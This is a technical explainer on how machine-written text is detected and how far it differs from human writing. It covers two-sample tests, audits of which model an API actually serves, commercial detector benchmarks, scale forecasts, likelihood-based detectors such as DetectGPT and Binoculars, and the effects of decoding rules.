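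To fix this, they dropped the machine–machine term during training. The network still learns to draw human texts together and away from machine texts, but it no longer has to make all the machine texts alike. They kept the full formula for testing because, without that term, two identical collections would have a negative distance.

For ChatGPT alone, with 1,000 training paragraphs, the new test detected the difference 92% of the time, barely more than the 91% for an ordinary deep kernel. For a mixture of ChatGPT and two sizes of GPT-2, the new test detected it 80% of the time, compared with 62% for the ordinary deep kernel and 25% for a test based on classifier accuracy. The new test also did better on models absent from its training data, with 60–78% against 32–51%. The gain was mostly in comparing groups of sentences. On single ChatGPT sentences, with the full training set, the new method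 had an AUROC of 0.962, the same as a classifier built on the same network.

These results come from GPT-2, early ChatGPT and other models of their time, so the figures are useful for comparing methods but are weak evidence about current text. Later work also casts some doubt on the view that machine text is more varied than human text. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) reports that human texts were further from one another than machine texts were in two large collections, and therefore treats machine text as the compact group.

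The 2024 method had a more serious problem with human texts from a new source. In *Deep Kernel Relative Test for Machine-Generated Text Detection*, Song, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that it wrongly flagged 10% of human samples from the same collection as its human reference texts, but 87–88% of human samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions and answers. The method was arguably right as a two-sample test, because those answers do come from a different distribution, but it was wrong about who wrote them.

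Song and colleagues replaced it with a relative test, which asks whether a text is closer to a human reference or a machine reference. In the same experiments, the relative test made no errors on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) also presents its detector as a relative test. A relative test suits someone who needs to decide whether a person or a machine wrote a text, but it does not measure how far a model is from human writers, because a text can be closer to the human reference than to the machine one and still be far from it.

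### Checking which model a company serves

Some differences can only be found by comparing collections of texts. Many companies sell access to open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, and a company might save money by running a compressed version without telling its customers. Any single reply from the compressed version could easily have come from the original, but the two versions differ in how often they produce each reply.

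Gao, Liang and Guestrin used two-sample tests to detect whether a language model had been altered. For each of 25 Wikipedia passages, they drew about ten continuations from the official model and about ten from an altered one, and compared only continuations of the same passage. The test with a kernel that counts the positions where two continuations match detected compression and watermarking with a median power of 77.4%. It also detected brief further training on computer code more than half the time, even though the test passages had nothing to do with code.

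They then audited 31 services from nine companies in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from Meta's published models. They flagged a service only if it differed from both the full-precision model and a standard 16-bit version, because using 16-bit precision is a harmless way to save computing resources. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One company's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the official version as GPT-3.5-Turbo was, with a squared MMD of 0.03.

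Later methods need fewer queries or allow for more kinds of harmless variation. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports better detection than MMD for the same number of queries. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses another test on collections. With 250 requests per audit, it separates all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models from honest service, including swaps between Claude models. But *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that an honest company may choose its own temperature (a setting for how random the output is), cutoffs or default instructions. Comparing the company's output with a single reference setup would confuse those choices with a swapped model. Comparisons with people have the same difficulty because human writing has no single official version.

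### What the two numbers tell you about distance

A classifier's accuracy is easier to interpret than an MMD because it converts directly into a minimum total variation distance. The size of an MMD depends on the kernel, so it is informative only when compared with other distances from the same kernel, such as those between known models or between two random halves of the human texts. For example, the MMD between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5-Turbo was only 0.03, but the test detected every swap between them in simulations.

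If the kernel's scores run from 0 to 1, the MMD does give a lower bound on total variation distance (TV). The probability that the two distributions share cancels out of the formula, and the remainder contributes at most TV² × (1 + 1 − 0), so

TV ≥ MMD/√2.

For the replies to complaints, a kernel that scores 1 when two replies open in the same way and 0 otherwise gives MMD² = 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The lower bound on the distance is then 0.3, which is the exact distance, though the bound is usually looser. Like accuracy, the MMD gives no upper bound, because an unsuitable kernel can miss a difference of any size, as with "yes sir" and "yes madam".

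A fixed kernel needs no training data, so every text can go into the test, which helps when texts are scarce. But the test compares every pair of texts, so 10,000 on each side require about 200 million comparisons. It can also miss a difference when most features are irrelevant. Bischoff and colleagues compared two distributions that differed in only one feature, with 10,000 samples from each. As they raised the number of features to 1,000, only the classifier kept detecting the difference consistently; a Gaussian kernel with a fixed bandwidth did not. A model whose only oddity is one overused phrase would present the same problem, and a classifier or a trained kernel would be more likely to detect the difference.

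## How reliably can text from current models be detected, and does scale make it harder?

Commercial detectors catch nearly everything that the leading models of 2026 write in reply to a short, ordinary prompt, and they rarely flag human writing. They miss more when the prompt includes samples of one author's work and asks for a new piece in the same style. Researchers predicted in 2019, and again in 2023, that larger models would be harder to detect. Early experiments with small base models gave some evidence for this, but it hasn't happened with chatbots so far.

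### Epoch AI's test

For its July 2026 test, Epoch AI collected 495 human passages of about 500 words from 99 well-known authors, a third each from blogs, fiction and scientific writing. All date from before 2022. The machine passages came from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released between February and May 2026. For each author, each model received five passages and wrote a new piece in the same style, on a subject it chose. Epoch AI then turned the topic of that piece into a basic prompt, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", and gave it to the same model. This produced 297 imitations and 297 basic-prompt passages. Epoch AI removed titles and headings so that detectors couldn't rely on them.

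Three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, then judged every passage:

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged (of 495) | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Basic-prompt passages missed (of 297) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Imitations missed (of 297) | 30 | 32 | 53 |

Of Originality.ai's 19 false positives, 16 were fiction. The imitations that the detectors missed were mostly scientific writing. In this breakdown, every figure is out of 99 passages:

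| Imitations missed | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| Fiction | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Scientific writing | 25 | 24 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 14 | 14 |

Pangram did worst on Gemini's scientific imitations, missing 16 of 33. With so few passages, its true miss rate on them could be from about a third to three fifths. No model was the hardest for all three detectors. Originality.ai did worst on GPT-5.5, whose text Pangram nearly always detected.

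### What the error rates say about distance

For the basic prompts, Pangram's detection rate minus its false-positive rate puts the lower bound on total variation distance at 1, the maximum.

A run without errors could be partly luck, so a cautious estimate of the distance is slightly lower. A detector that misses more than 1.2% of machine-written passages would have less than a one-in-forty chance of catching all 297. The same calculation for the 495 human passages puts the false-positive rate below 0.8%. Together, these limits give a distance of at least 0.98. The human passages aren't fully independent, since each author contributed five, and counting each author once lowers the bound to about 0.95.

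For the imitations, Pangram's results give a bound of 267/297, or about 0.9. The same allowance for luck lowers it to 0.85. The 0.9 treats Pangram's "Mixed" verdicts as misses. Counting them as detections instead cuts the misses from 30 to 18 and raises the bound to 0.94. This adds no false positives here, because no human passage received a "Mixed" verdict, but it can elsewhere. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives for Pangram and GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT, but more when it counted "mixed" labels as AI.

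These bounds apply only to 500-word passages by well-known authors writing before 2022 and text from an equal mixture of three 2026 models. Epoch AI matched topics between the imitations and the basic-prompt passages but not between the machine passages and the human ones, so the distances of 1 and 0.9 may include differences in subject matter and period as well as in writing. Both prompts used the same topics, so the rise in Pangram's misses from 0 to 30 must come almost entirely from the request to imitate an author.

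### Tests with matched topics

Detection remains almost perfect when the human and machine texts share their topics. In the matched passages that Jabarian and Imas collected, Pangram made no errors on novel excerpts or résumés. On news, it flagged 0.08% of the human articles and missed at most 0.33% of the articles by any one model, which implies a distance above 0.99. It did worst on restaurant reviews by Gemini 2.0 Flash. It missed 2% of those and flagged 0.75% of the human reviews, which still implies a distance of 0.97. These results slightly overstate Pangram's accuracy because Jabarian and Imas picked the best threshold for each genre using the same texts they tested.

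Some people can detect machine-written text as well as Pangram. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust…*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave readers 300 English non-fiction articles, half of them by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's o1-Pro. Every machine article had a human counterpart with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. Five readers who often used language models for writing judged all 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one, an article by o1-Pro. The vote remained accurate even when the researchers had paraphrased the machine articles or told the model to write more like a human.

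Four other readers, who seldom or never used language models for writing, judged the first 60 of these articles. They caught 57% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. Their verdicts imply a distance of only about 0.05, compared with 1 for the experienced readers' vote on the same articles. Inexperience with language models probably explains much of the earlier evidence that people can't recognise machine text. But there were only five experienced readers, and the researchers recruited four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of an early top scorer. One of the five caught only 17% of o1-Pro's ordinary articles, so the near-perfect result applies to the group's vote rather than to each reader.

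### Chatbots as detectors

General-purpose language models have recently become as good as specialised detectors at identifying machine-written text. Desai and colleagues tested 72 models, released between July 2024 and November 2026, without examples or web access. They ran ten of the models on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including peer reviews, student essays, news and fiction. Pangram 4.1, the newest version of a specialised detector, matched Gemini 4 Carbon's 97% detection rate. Pangram flagged none of the English human texts, and Gemini flagged one. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught nearly 99% of the machine texts and flagged about 0.1% of the human ones.

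One author works for Pangram's developer, and the datasets include passages from Epoch AI and from Jabarian and Imas, so the evidence is not entirely independent. The models could also have seen some of the public documents during training. To check, the researchers tested them on 200 stories from after their training data ended, and accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the other fiction. The best models weren't relying on dates, since changing every year in 190 documents to 2026 altered no more verdicts than running the same prompt twice.

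Detection is less reliable for some kinds of text. In *SnapJudge* (2026), Pangram 4 caught only 32% of AI-written mathematical proofs when tested on text extracted from PDF files. Detectors that the researchers built for such documents caught more than 90%, so the machine-written proofs did differ from human ones, but in ways that Pangram mostly missed. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period that should contain almost no machine text, but it caught only 71% of the machine texts in a set of non-English languages.

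### The forecast from GPT-2

The idea that larger models would be harder to detect came from experiments with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI and its partners tested a simple classifier that used only words and word pairs. It was 88% accurate on text from the smallest model and 74% accurate on text from the largest. When the models could choose only among the 40 most probable tokens at each step, its accuracy was 97% and 93%. Detectors trained on a small model's text also did worse on a large model's text, while those trained on a large model's text still worked well on a small model's. OpenAI and its partners inferred that text would become harder to detect as models grew.

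The simple classifier's accuracies of 88% on a smaller model and 74% on the largest imply distances from human writing of at least 0.76 and 0.48. A stronger neural classifier in the same report was about 95% accurate on the largest model, which implies a distance of at least 0.9. The decoding rules may have differed between these tests, but the simple classifier clearly missed much of the difference between the largest model's text and human writing. Its falling accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how much the true distance changed.

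In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues tried to estimate the distance between GPT-2's text and human web text directly. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so there are more than 100 trillion possible three-token sequences, far too many to estimate each one's probability by counting. So they sorted the tokens into five groups and replaced each token with its group, which left only 125 possible three-group sequences. The estimated distance fell with each increase in model size, for every sequence length they tried. They also trained small networks on an artificial language simple enough that they could calculate the distance exactly, and it was again smaller for larger networks.

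These results were the evidence for their forecast that reliable detection would become harder as models advanced. The view was still in circulation in December 2025, in an article by Tewari (2025), *It's starting to look like we'll never come up with a good way…*

The GPT-2 estimates are weak evidence about the full distance, because grouping tokens can hide differences. If "big" and "huge" are in the same group, a model that writes "huge" wherever people write "big" will be indistinguishable from people on this measure. A larger model could match people better on the five groups and still choose noticeably different words within them. The forecast also assumes that more advanced models imitate human text more closely. This is plausible for GPT-2, a base model trained only to predict text, but developers train chatbots to do something else.

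The assistants of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-2 or the ChatGPT of 2023, but detectors still catch nearly all the text these assistants write from plain prompts. Better detectors can't fully explain this, because the distance they measure between model and human text is a lower bound on the true distance. On ordinary prompts, then, these assistants' writing has not converged with human writing as predicted.

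### Larger models also make better detectors

Scale can improve the detector as well as the writer. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) tested this with Grover, a model that writes news articles, in three sizes. The researchers also turned each size into a detector by training it further on 5,000 human and 5,000 machine articles or fewer. The detectors' accuracy on single articles was:

| | 124M writer | 355M writer | 1.5B writer |
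|---|---|---|---|
| 124M detector | 90.0% | 79.4% | 71.3% |
| 355M detector | 98.7% | 91.0% | 79.5% |
| 1.5B detector | 99.8% | 98.7% | 91.6% |

Detection accuracy falls as the model generating the text gets larger and rises as the detector gets larger. When the two are the same size, accuracy stays at about 90% as they grow. An experiment that enlarged only one of them would therefore give a misleading picture of how scale affects detection.

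The largest detector still did worst on the largest writer. The distances implied by its accuracy fall from 0.996 for the smallest writer to 0.83 for the largest. An even larger detector might have raised the last figure, but the results are also compatible with larger writers producing text that is closer to human text. If the true distance shrank towards zero, the accuracy of any detector, whatever its size, would fall towards chance.

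Desai and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be better detectors. Across the 61 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the correlation between that score and detection accuracy was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. To be counted as correct, a model had to identify both who wrote the words and who came up with the ideas. On the words alone, accuracy in a sample of 860 documents rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. The sample included human texts that a model had rewritten or polished, which were the hardest to classify.

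All the models judged the same documents, as in a single column of the Grover table, so the results show that detectors improved but not whether they improved faster than generators. Newer models may also detect machine text better for reasons other than size, such as reasoning for longer or having seen more of it in training.

A new model may seem harder to detect because the detector is out of date. In experiments by Russell and colleagues, the likelihood-based detector Binoculars, at its strictest setting, detected 97% of GPT-4o's articles but only 10% of o1-Pro's. GPTZero fell from 100% to 77%, while Pangram detected every article by either model. Someone who used only Binoculars might have concluded that o1-Pro wrote almost like a person. Jabarian and Imas had a similar result with a free detector trained on GPT-2's output, which flagged about 78% of human-written news articles as machine-written.

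### Size and post-training change together

A 2026 chatbot is larger than GPT-2, but it has also had extensive post-training, was trained on different data and often uses a different decoding rule. Any of these could make its text easier or harder to detect. The high detection rates for assistants therefore don't refute the forecast for base models, since post-training could add more differences from human writing than scale removes.

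Comparisons among recent models also make it hard to isolate the effect of size. *LLMTrace* (2025) grouped models by size and measured how well two detectors could find the machine-written parts of mixed texts. The detectors did worst on the smallest models, scoring below 0.5 for those of up to 8 billion parameters and between about 0.7 and 0.9 for every larger group. The researchers note that the small models were rare in the detectors' training data, and there were only 32 texts from them, so the result may have little to do with size.

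To isolate the effect of size, a researcher would need to compare base models of several sizes from one family, with the same training data, prompts and decoding rule, and train a strong detector for each size. The GPT-2 and Grover experiments came fairly close, but they stopped at 1.5 billion parameters. Scale could therefore still bring base models closer to human writing even while the assistants built from them remain easy to detect.

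## Why can likelihood alone reveal machine-written text?

A language model usually assigns a higher probability to machine-written text than to human text on the same subject, even when it wrote neither. Comparing this probability with a threshold, without training a classifier, is called zero-shot detection. It worked very well on text from the models of 2019 to 2024. On some later collections of text it does no better than chance, and on others it rates human text as more machine-like than machine-written text.

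### Log-likelihood and token ranks

The simplest score is the average log-likelihood per token,

(1/n) × [log q(x₁) + log q(x₂ | x₁) + … + log q(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)],

where q is the scoring model's probability for each token given the text before it. Minus the log-probability of a token is its surprisal, which is high when the token is improbable.

Suppose the text so far is "The soup was", and the scoring model gives these (invented) probabilities for the next word:

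| Next word | Probability | Surprisal in bits (base-2 logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| hot | 1/2 | 1 |
| cold | 1/4 | 2 |
| good | 1/8 | 3 |
| haunted | 1/8 | 3 |

A machine writes "hot" and a person writes "haunted". One word proves nothing, but such differences add up over a longer text.

Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) built *GLTR*, a tool that shows readers how each word ranks among the scoring model's predictions. It colours a word green if it ranks in the top 10, yellow if in the top 100, red if in the top 1,000, and purple otherwise. They assumed that text generators keep their output fluent by choosing mostly from the top predictions, and that people often choose lower-ranked words.

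They tested this on 150 human texts and 150 machine texts, with GPT-2 writing two thirds of the machine texts. The human texts used words outside the model's top 100 predictions about 2.4 times as often as the machine texts did. A simple classifier that used only the share of words in each colour band had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for one that used average probability and 0.63 for one that used word counts. Thirty-five students identified real and fake texts with 54% accuracy without the colours and 72% with them.

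### DetectGPT: rewriting the text

A text may have a high likelihood just because its subject is easy to predict. A passage that counts from one to twenty is predictable whoever wrote it. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, therefore compared each text with slightly altered versions of itself:

1. Remove random two-word stretches until 15% of the words are gone.
2. Have a second model, T5, fill the gaps.
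3. Calculate the log-likelihood of the rewritten text under the scoring model.
4. Repeat this about 100 times and average the results.

The score is how far the log-likelihood falls:

d(x) = log q(x) − average of log q(rewritten x).

In practice they also divide by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log-likelihoods. In the soup example, suppose T5 proposes "cold" and "good" as replacements, with an average log-probability of −2.5. Replacing "hot" then lowers the log-probability by 1.5 bits on average, and replacing "haunted" raises it by 0.5.

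Mitchell and colleagues describe this as measuring curvature. Similar texts can be pictured as neighbouring points on a landscape, with log-likelihood as the height. On a plain slope, steps uphill and downhill cancel out, so the average change is about zero. Near a peak, almost every step leads down, and the average fall shows how sharply the ground curves. They claim that a model's samples lie near such peaks in its own likelihood, while human texts have no clear tendency to do so. The peaks are only local. A sampled text is more probable than most of its close rewrites, but usually far from the most probable text the model could write.

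DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.95 on news articles generated by the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier zero-shot method. Across news articles from five models, DetectGPT averaged 0.97 and plain log-likelihood averaged 0.83.

### Fast-DetectGPT: resampling the tokens

DetectGPT is slow because changing a word changes the context of every later word, so the scoring model has to process each rewrite from the start. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, leave the text as it is and ask, at each position, what other tokens the model could have chosen there. The score is

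(log q(x) − μ) / σ,

where μ is the log-likelihood the text would have on average if the model redrew each token separately, with the original text before it. σ is the standard deviation of that log-likelihood. Both can be calculated from the probabilities the model produces in a single pass. In the example, μ is −(1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3) = −1.75 and σ is about 0.83. "Hot" scores (−1 + 1.75)/0.83, or 0.9, and "haunted" scores −1.5.

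This cut the time for one set of experiments from 22 hours to four minutes and improved accuracy. The average AUROC on five open models rose from 0.96 to 0.99. On text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, scored with the small open model GPT-Neo, it rose from 0.72 to 0.93.

### Binoculars: dividing by the expected surprisal

Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, use two similar language models. The score is

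log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity.

The numerator is the text's average surprisal under the first model. The denominator is the average cross-entropy between the two models' predictions, which at each position is −Σ q₁(v) log q₂(v), summed over all tokens v. This estimates how surprising machine-written text would be at that position. A low score means the text is more predictable than expected, and so probably machine-written.

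Suppose the second model assigns "hot" a probability of 1/4 and "cold" 1/2, but assigns the other words the same probabilities as the first model. The cross-entropy is 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 2 bits. "Hot" then scores 1/2 and "haunted" scores 3/2.

| Score | "hot" | "haunted" | Machine text tends to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −1 | −3 | high |
| DetectGPT (before dividing by the spread) | 1.5 | −0.5 | high |
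| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.9 | −1.5 | high |
| Binoculars | 0.5 | 1.5 | low |

In the original tests, Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

### Where the gap comes from

Call the distribution of human texts P and the distribution of the model's texts Q, and let the same model do the scoring. The entropy H of a distribution is the average surprisal of its texts under its own probabilities, so it is low for a source that keeps producing the same few things. The average log-likelihood of the model's own texts is therefore −H(Q). For human texts, it is

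Σ P(x) log Q(x) = Σ P(x) log P(x) − Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)] = −H(P) − KL(P‖Q).

Subtracting the second average from the first gives the mean gap between machine and human text:

gap = H(P) + KL(P‖Q) − H(Q).

In the soup example, suppose people choose each of the four words a quarter of the time. Then H(P) is 2 bits, H(Q) is 1.75 bits and KL(P‖Q) is 0.25 bits. The gap is 0.5 bits, half because the model's choices are less varied than people's (2 − 1.75) and half because the model has the wrong probabilities.

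A gap can therefore come from low entropy in the model, errors in its predictions, or both. Decoding rules that truncate the distribution lower the entropy of the output, and post-training may too. Bao and colleagues suspect that post-training explains why their method detected ChatGPT more easily than GPT-3.

Their scores suggest that low entropy was the main cause in their experiments. Machine text typically scored about 3 and human text about 0. Text sampled directly from the scoring model's probabilities should also average about 0, because μ is the average that such sampling produces. So the human text was about as predictable as an ordinary sample from the model, and the machine text was unusually predictable. The generation process probably favoured likely tokens. *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (Luo, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives one possible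 reason in its account of a similar experiment, where the default setup allows only the 50 most probable tokens at each step.

### Recent results conflict

Perplexity alone still works well on some collections. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compared human answers to questions with answers of similar length by ChatGPT and Mistral-7B. Perplexity under five small scoring models separated human from machine answers with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.93. Under the largest version of GPT-2, the median perplexity was 26 for the human answers and 6 for ChatGPT's. Machine text usually has lower perplexity than human text, as in *GLTR*, although the paper calls this a "polarity inversion". Both generators are old, so these results don't show how well the method works on 2026 models.

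Other collections reverse the order. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, tested the same detectors on general text and on imitations of particular writers. For the blog imitations, they showed each model a few of the author's posts. For the literary ones, they trained small base models further on the books of one author, such as Jane Austen or Mark Twain. An AUROC below 0.5 means that human text tended to look more machine-like than machine text did:

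| Machine text | Log-likelihood AUROC | Fast-DetectGPT AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, general text | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| BLOOMZ, general text | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, blog imitations | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, blog imitations | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-4B, literary imitations | 0.09 | 0.09 |

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) reports that Binoculars was only 50.3% accurate on a collection in which most of the machine text came from BLOOMZ. Although that accuracy is close to chance, the AUROC was 0.217, far from the chance value of 0.5. Either the human texts really did have lower scores, or the calculation treated high scores as evidence of a machine when Binoculars uses low ones. In both cases, the scores contained information that was lost because the threshold was badly placed.

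By the entropy formula, the gap is negative if H(Q) is greater than H(P) + KL(P‖Q). Raising the temperature can cause this. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) found an example with Llama-3.2-3B in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*. The model's texts had a perplexity of 4.1 at a temperature of 0.7 and 38.1 at a temperature of 1, compared with 14.3 for the human texts.

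### The wrong scoring model

A detector rarely knows which model wrote a text, so a different model usually does the scoring. Call its distribution S. The same derivation then gives

gap = [H(P) + KL(P‖S)] − [H(Q) + KL(Q‖S)].

The new term, KL(Q‖S), measures how badly the scoring model predicts the machine that wrote the text. If it is large enough, the machine text gets a lower likelihood than the human text.

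For news articles written by Llama-2-13B, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.93 when Llama-2 scored its own text and 0.70 when Bao and colleagues used two older open models instead. They suspect that the older models' training data had too little in common with Llama-2's. A mismatch between the scoring and writing models isn't always a problem, though. In Baidya and colleagues' tests, the smallest GPT-2 separated ChatGPT's answers from human ones with an AUROC of 0.91.

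Companies often don't release all the probabilities needed to score a text with their models. *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the missing probabilities from the available ones, so that a proprietary model can be used for scoring.

A poor match could also explain the reversal on literary imitations. Gao and colleagues trained a classifier to separate general human writing from the human literary passages, then applied it to the machine texts. It scored the literary imitations as more literary than the originals. If the small models exaggerated the writers' styles, the imitations would be harder for a general-purpose scoring model to predict than the originals.

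### Prompts the detector can't see

A model's text is probable given its prompt, but a detector usually has to score the text without the prompt. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The word "capybara" is almost certain to appear given that prompt, but unlikely without it. The reply's log-perplexity was 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text, so a detector using perplexity alone would have attributed it to a person.

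Binoculars correctly classified the reply as machine-written. The reply scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, because its strange subject raised the expected surprisal as well as the actual surprisal. Binoculars also missed only 1% more texts than usual when Hans and colleagues told a Llama model to write like a pirate.

The effect of a missing prompt may fade as a text goes on and supplies its own context. Gehrmann and colleagues saw signs of this in their examples. In *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection*, Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) found that scores vary more from token to token near the start of a text than later on. They point out that most of these methods average the token scores, so the unreliable early ones count as much as the rest. Their own method adjusts each token's score using its neighbours before averaging.

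### Human text that is easy to predict

If H(P) is low, human text can be as predictable as machine text. Writers have few choices in legal boilerplate, standard business letters and encyclopedia entries. This fits Janga and Zhan's finding that a single log-likelihood threshold flagged many more human Wikipedia passages as machine-written than human news passages.

Famous texts are an extreme case because models have often memorised them. The US Constitution has a Binoculars score of 0.76, well inside the machine range, and 3 of the 11 famous texts tested by Hans and colleagues fell below the threshold. The Constitution's low score reflects how easily a language model could produce the text, even though people wrote it. Memorisation may also have contributed to the reversal on literary imitations, since the human passages came from well-known books that were probably in the scoring model's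 training data.

People writing in a second language may also rely on common words and set phrases, which would lower the surprisal of their text. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48–76% of English essays by non-native speakers. But Binoculars was correct on 99.67% of the essays from a website for learners of English, and correcting the grammar made no difference to its accuracy. The two tests used different essays and detectors, so their results don't contradict each other, but the Binoculars result shows that a likelihood-based detector can have a low error rate on second-language writing.

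Replacing the likelihood score with a trained classifier doesn't necessarily help with formal writing. Creanga and Dinu's classifier, trained on labelled examples, flagged 76.3% of scientific abstracts written by humans as machine-written.

### What a likelihood gap shows about distance from humans

Thresholding a likelihood score gives a test for machine-written text, and any such test gives a lower bound on the total variation distance between human and machine text. A score that ranks texts backwards works just as well, because a detector could swap its verdicts. The AUROC of 0.09 on Qwen3-4B's literary imitations then becomes 0.91, which means that the total variation distance between the imitations and the originals is at least 0.57.

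The mean gap is much harder to interpret because it can be zero even when human and machine text differ. Suppose a model opens its replies in four ways, equally often, and people always use the first. Every opening has a surprisal of 2 bits under the model, so human and machine openings have the same average log-likelihood, even though the distance between them is 0.75. In the formula, H(P) is 0 and KL(P‖Q) and H(Q) are both 2 bits, so the model's error and its greater variety cancel out.

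Something similar seems to have happened with Llama-2-13B. When it scored its own continuations of Wikipedia passages against the human originals, plain log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance. Fast-DetectGPT, using the same model and kind of text, had an AUROC of 0.88, which implies a distance of at least 0.5.

The gap in mean surprisal can also be large when human and model text differ only slightly. If 1% of human texts have 1,000 bits more surprisal than usual and the rest match the model's, the mean gap is 10 bits, but the distance between the two distributions is only about 0.01.

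Averaging also discards how surprisal varies within a text. Luo and colleagues show that human text has a higher share of tokens that the scoring model rates as improbable, so its log-probabilities fluctuate more. They measure this fluctuation separately from the average. The measure is weak on 30-word passages, which may contain few improbable tokens, and improves as passages get longer.

Researchers also can't tell from the gap how much of it is due to model error. They can measure H(P) + KL(P‖Q) by scoring human texts, but they would need the true probabilities of human writing to separate the two terms. If the gap stays the same as models improve, KL(P‖Q) and H(Q) may both have fallen.

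Machine-written text can differ from human text even when the model predicts people perfectly. Suppose people finish the soup sentence with the probabilities in the first table, which match the model's, but the program always picks the most probable word. It writes "hot" every time, while people write it half the time. The program's choice has a surprisal of 1 bit, compared with an average of 1.75 bits for human choices, and the distance between the two distributions is 0.5.

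## How much of the difference comes from the way words are sampled?

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and a decoding rule uses them to pick one. A rule that forbids improbable words can make long passages almost completely distinguishable from human ones, even if the model's probabilities are perfect. Text generated without the rule still differs from human writing. Base models' text becomes more erratic as it gets longer, while assistants put so much probability on a few words that removing the rule makes less difference.

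### Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling

Suppose the text so far is "She opened the", and a model gives five possible next words the invented probabilities in the second column. The other columns show each word's chance under different decoding rules, in rounded percentages:

| Next word | Model | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 3 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 48 | 76 | 33 | 60 | 53 |
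| letter | 20 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 22 |
| window | 12 | 5 | 16 | 15 | 13 |
| box | 11 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 12 |
| piano | 9 | 3 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

A temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Temperatures below 1 make the likely words even more likely, and temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more equal. At 1 the program samples from the model's original probabilities, and as T approaches 0 it picks the most probable word almost every time. Temperature never rules a word out completely, but two other methods do. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable words. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of top words whose probabilities add up to at least p.

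If people chose among these words exactly as the model predicts, they would write "box" or "piano" 20% of the time. Top-k sampling excludes both, so the total variation distance for this one word is 0.2.

Developers truncate because a model also gives small probabilities to thousands of unsuitable words, and some of them will come up in a long text. Truncation leaves fewer strange words for people to notice, but it makes common words slightly too common, which a program can detect. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) compared untruncated 192-token passages from GPT-2 with passages sampled from the top 40 tokens. Students who had practised on ten examples were 71% accurate on the untruncated text and 64% accurate on the truncated text, while a trained classifier's AUROC rose from 0.92 to 0.99 with truncation.

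### How many human words truncation forbids

Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured how often people write something that a decoding rule would have forbidden. They gave a model the beginning of a human text, worked out which tokens the rule would allow next, and checked whether the writer's actual token was among them. They repeated this at every position. The exclusion rate is

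(human tokens outside the allowed set) / (all human tokens).

They averaged the rate over five open models, from GPT2-XL to Falcon2-11B, and over fiction, news and Wikipedia articles:

| Rule | Exclusion rate |
|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 1 | 49.5% |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.1% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.6 | 28.7% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 8.0% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 3.9% |
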